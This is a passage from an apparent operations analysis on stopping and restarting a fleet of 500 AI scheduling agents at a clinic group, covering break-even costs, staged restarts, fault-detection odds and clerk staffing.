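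The restart rules also affect when the duty manager should use the full stop. If every full stop lasted four hours and cost $148,000, she should use it only when she thinks the chance of a group-wide fault is above 5.6 percent. If a separate, quicker route for false alarms lets her clear one up in 30 minutes, the cost falls to $18,500 and the break-even chance to 0.7 percent, which makes her more willing to use the full stop when a fault is real.

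After a real fault, the agents return in stages: five for an hour, then 50 for four hours, then all 500. The first two stages handle 820 requests. If the repaired system still gets one request in 100 wrong, those stages will produce about eight errors and almost certainly reveal the problem. If it gets one in 10,000 wrong, they have only an 8 percent chance of revealing it, and the full system would then make about two errors a day. The first two stages would also miss a fault that occurs only on Mondays, or only when hundreds of agents compete for the same slots.

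Restarting in stages also prolongs the disruption. By the time all 500 agents are back, about 14,500 requests have had to wait, compared with 6,800 if all the agents had restarted after four hours. The group could shorten the queue by choosing the first 50 agents from the clinics where waiting does the most harm.

These rules depend on how many clerks are on duty. If 50 agents and all cancellations stop together, the clerks get 380 requests an hour, 80 more than they can handle. At night, the two clerks on duty can replace only five agents, so a limit of 50 would be far too high. The group would have to lower the limit in the evening, or bring in more clerks before giving every night-shift employee the same power to stop agents as the day shift has.
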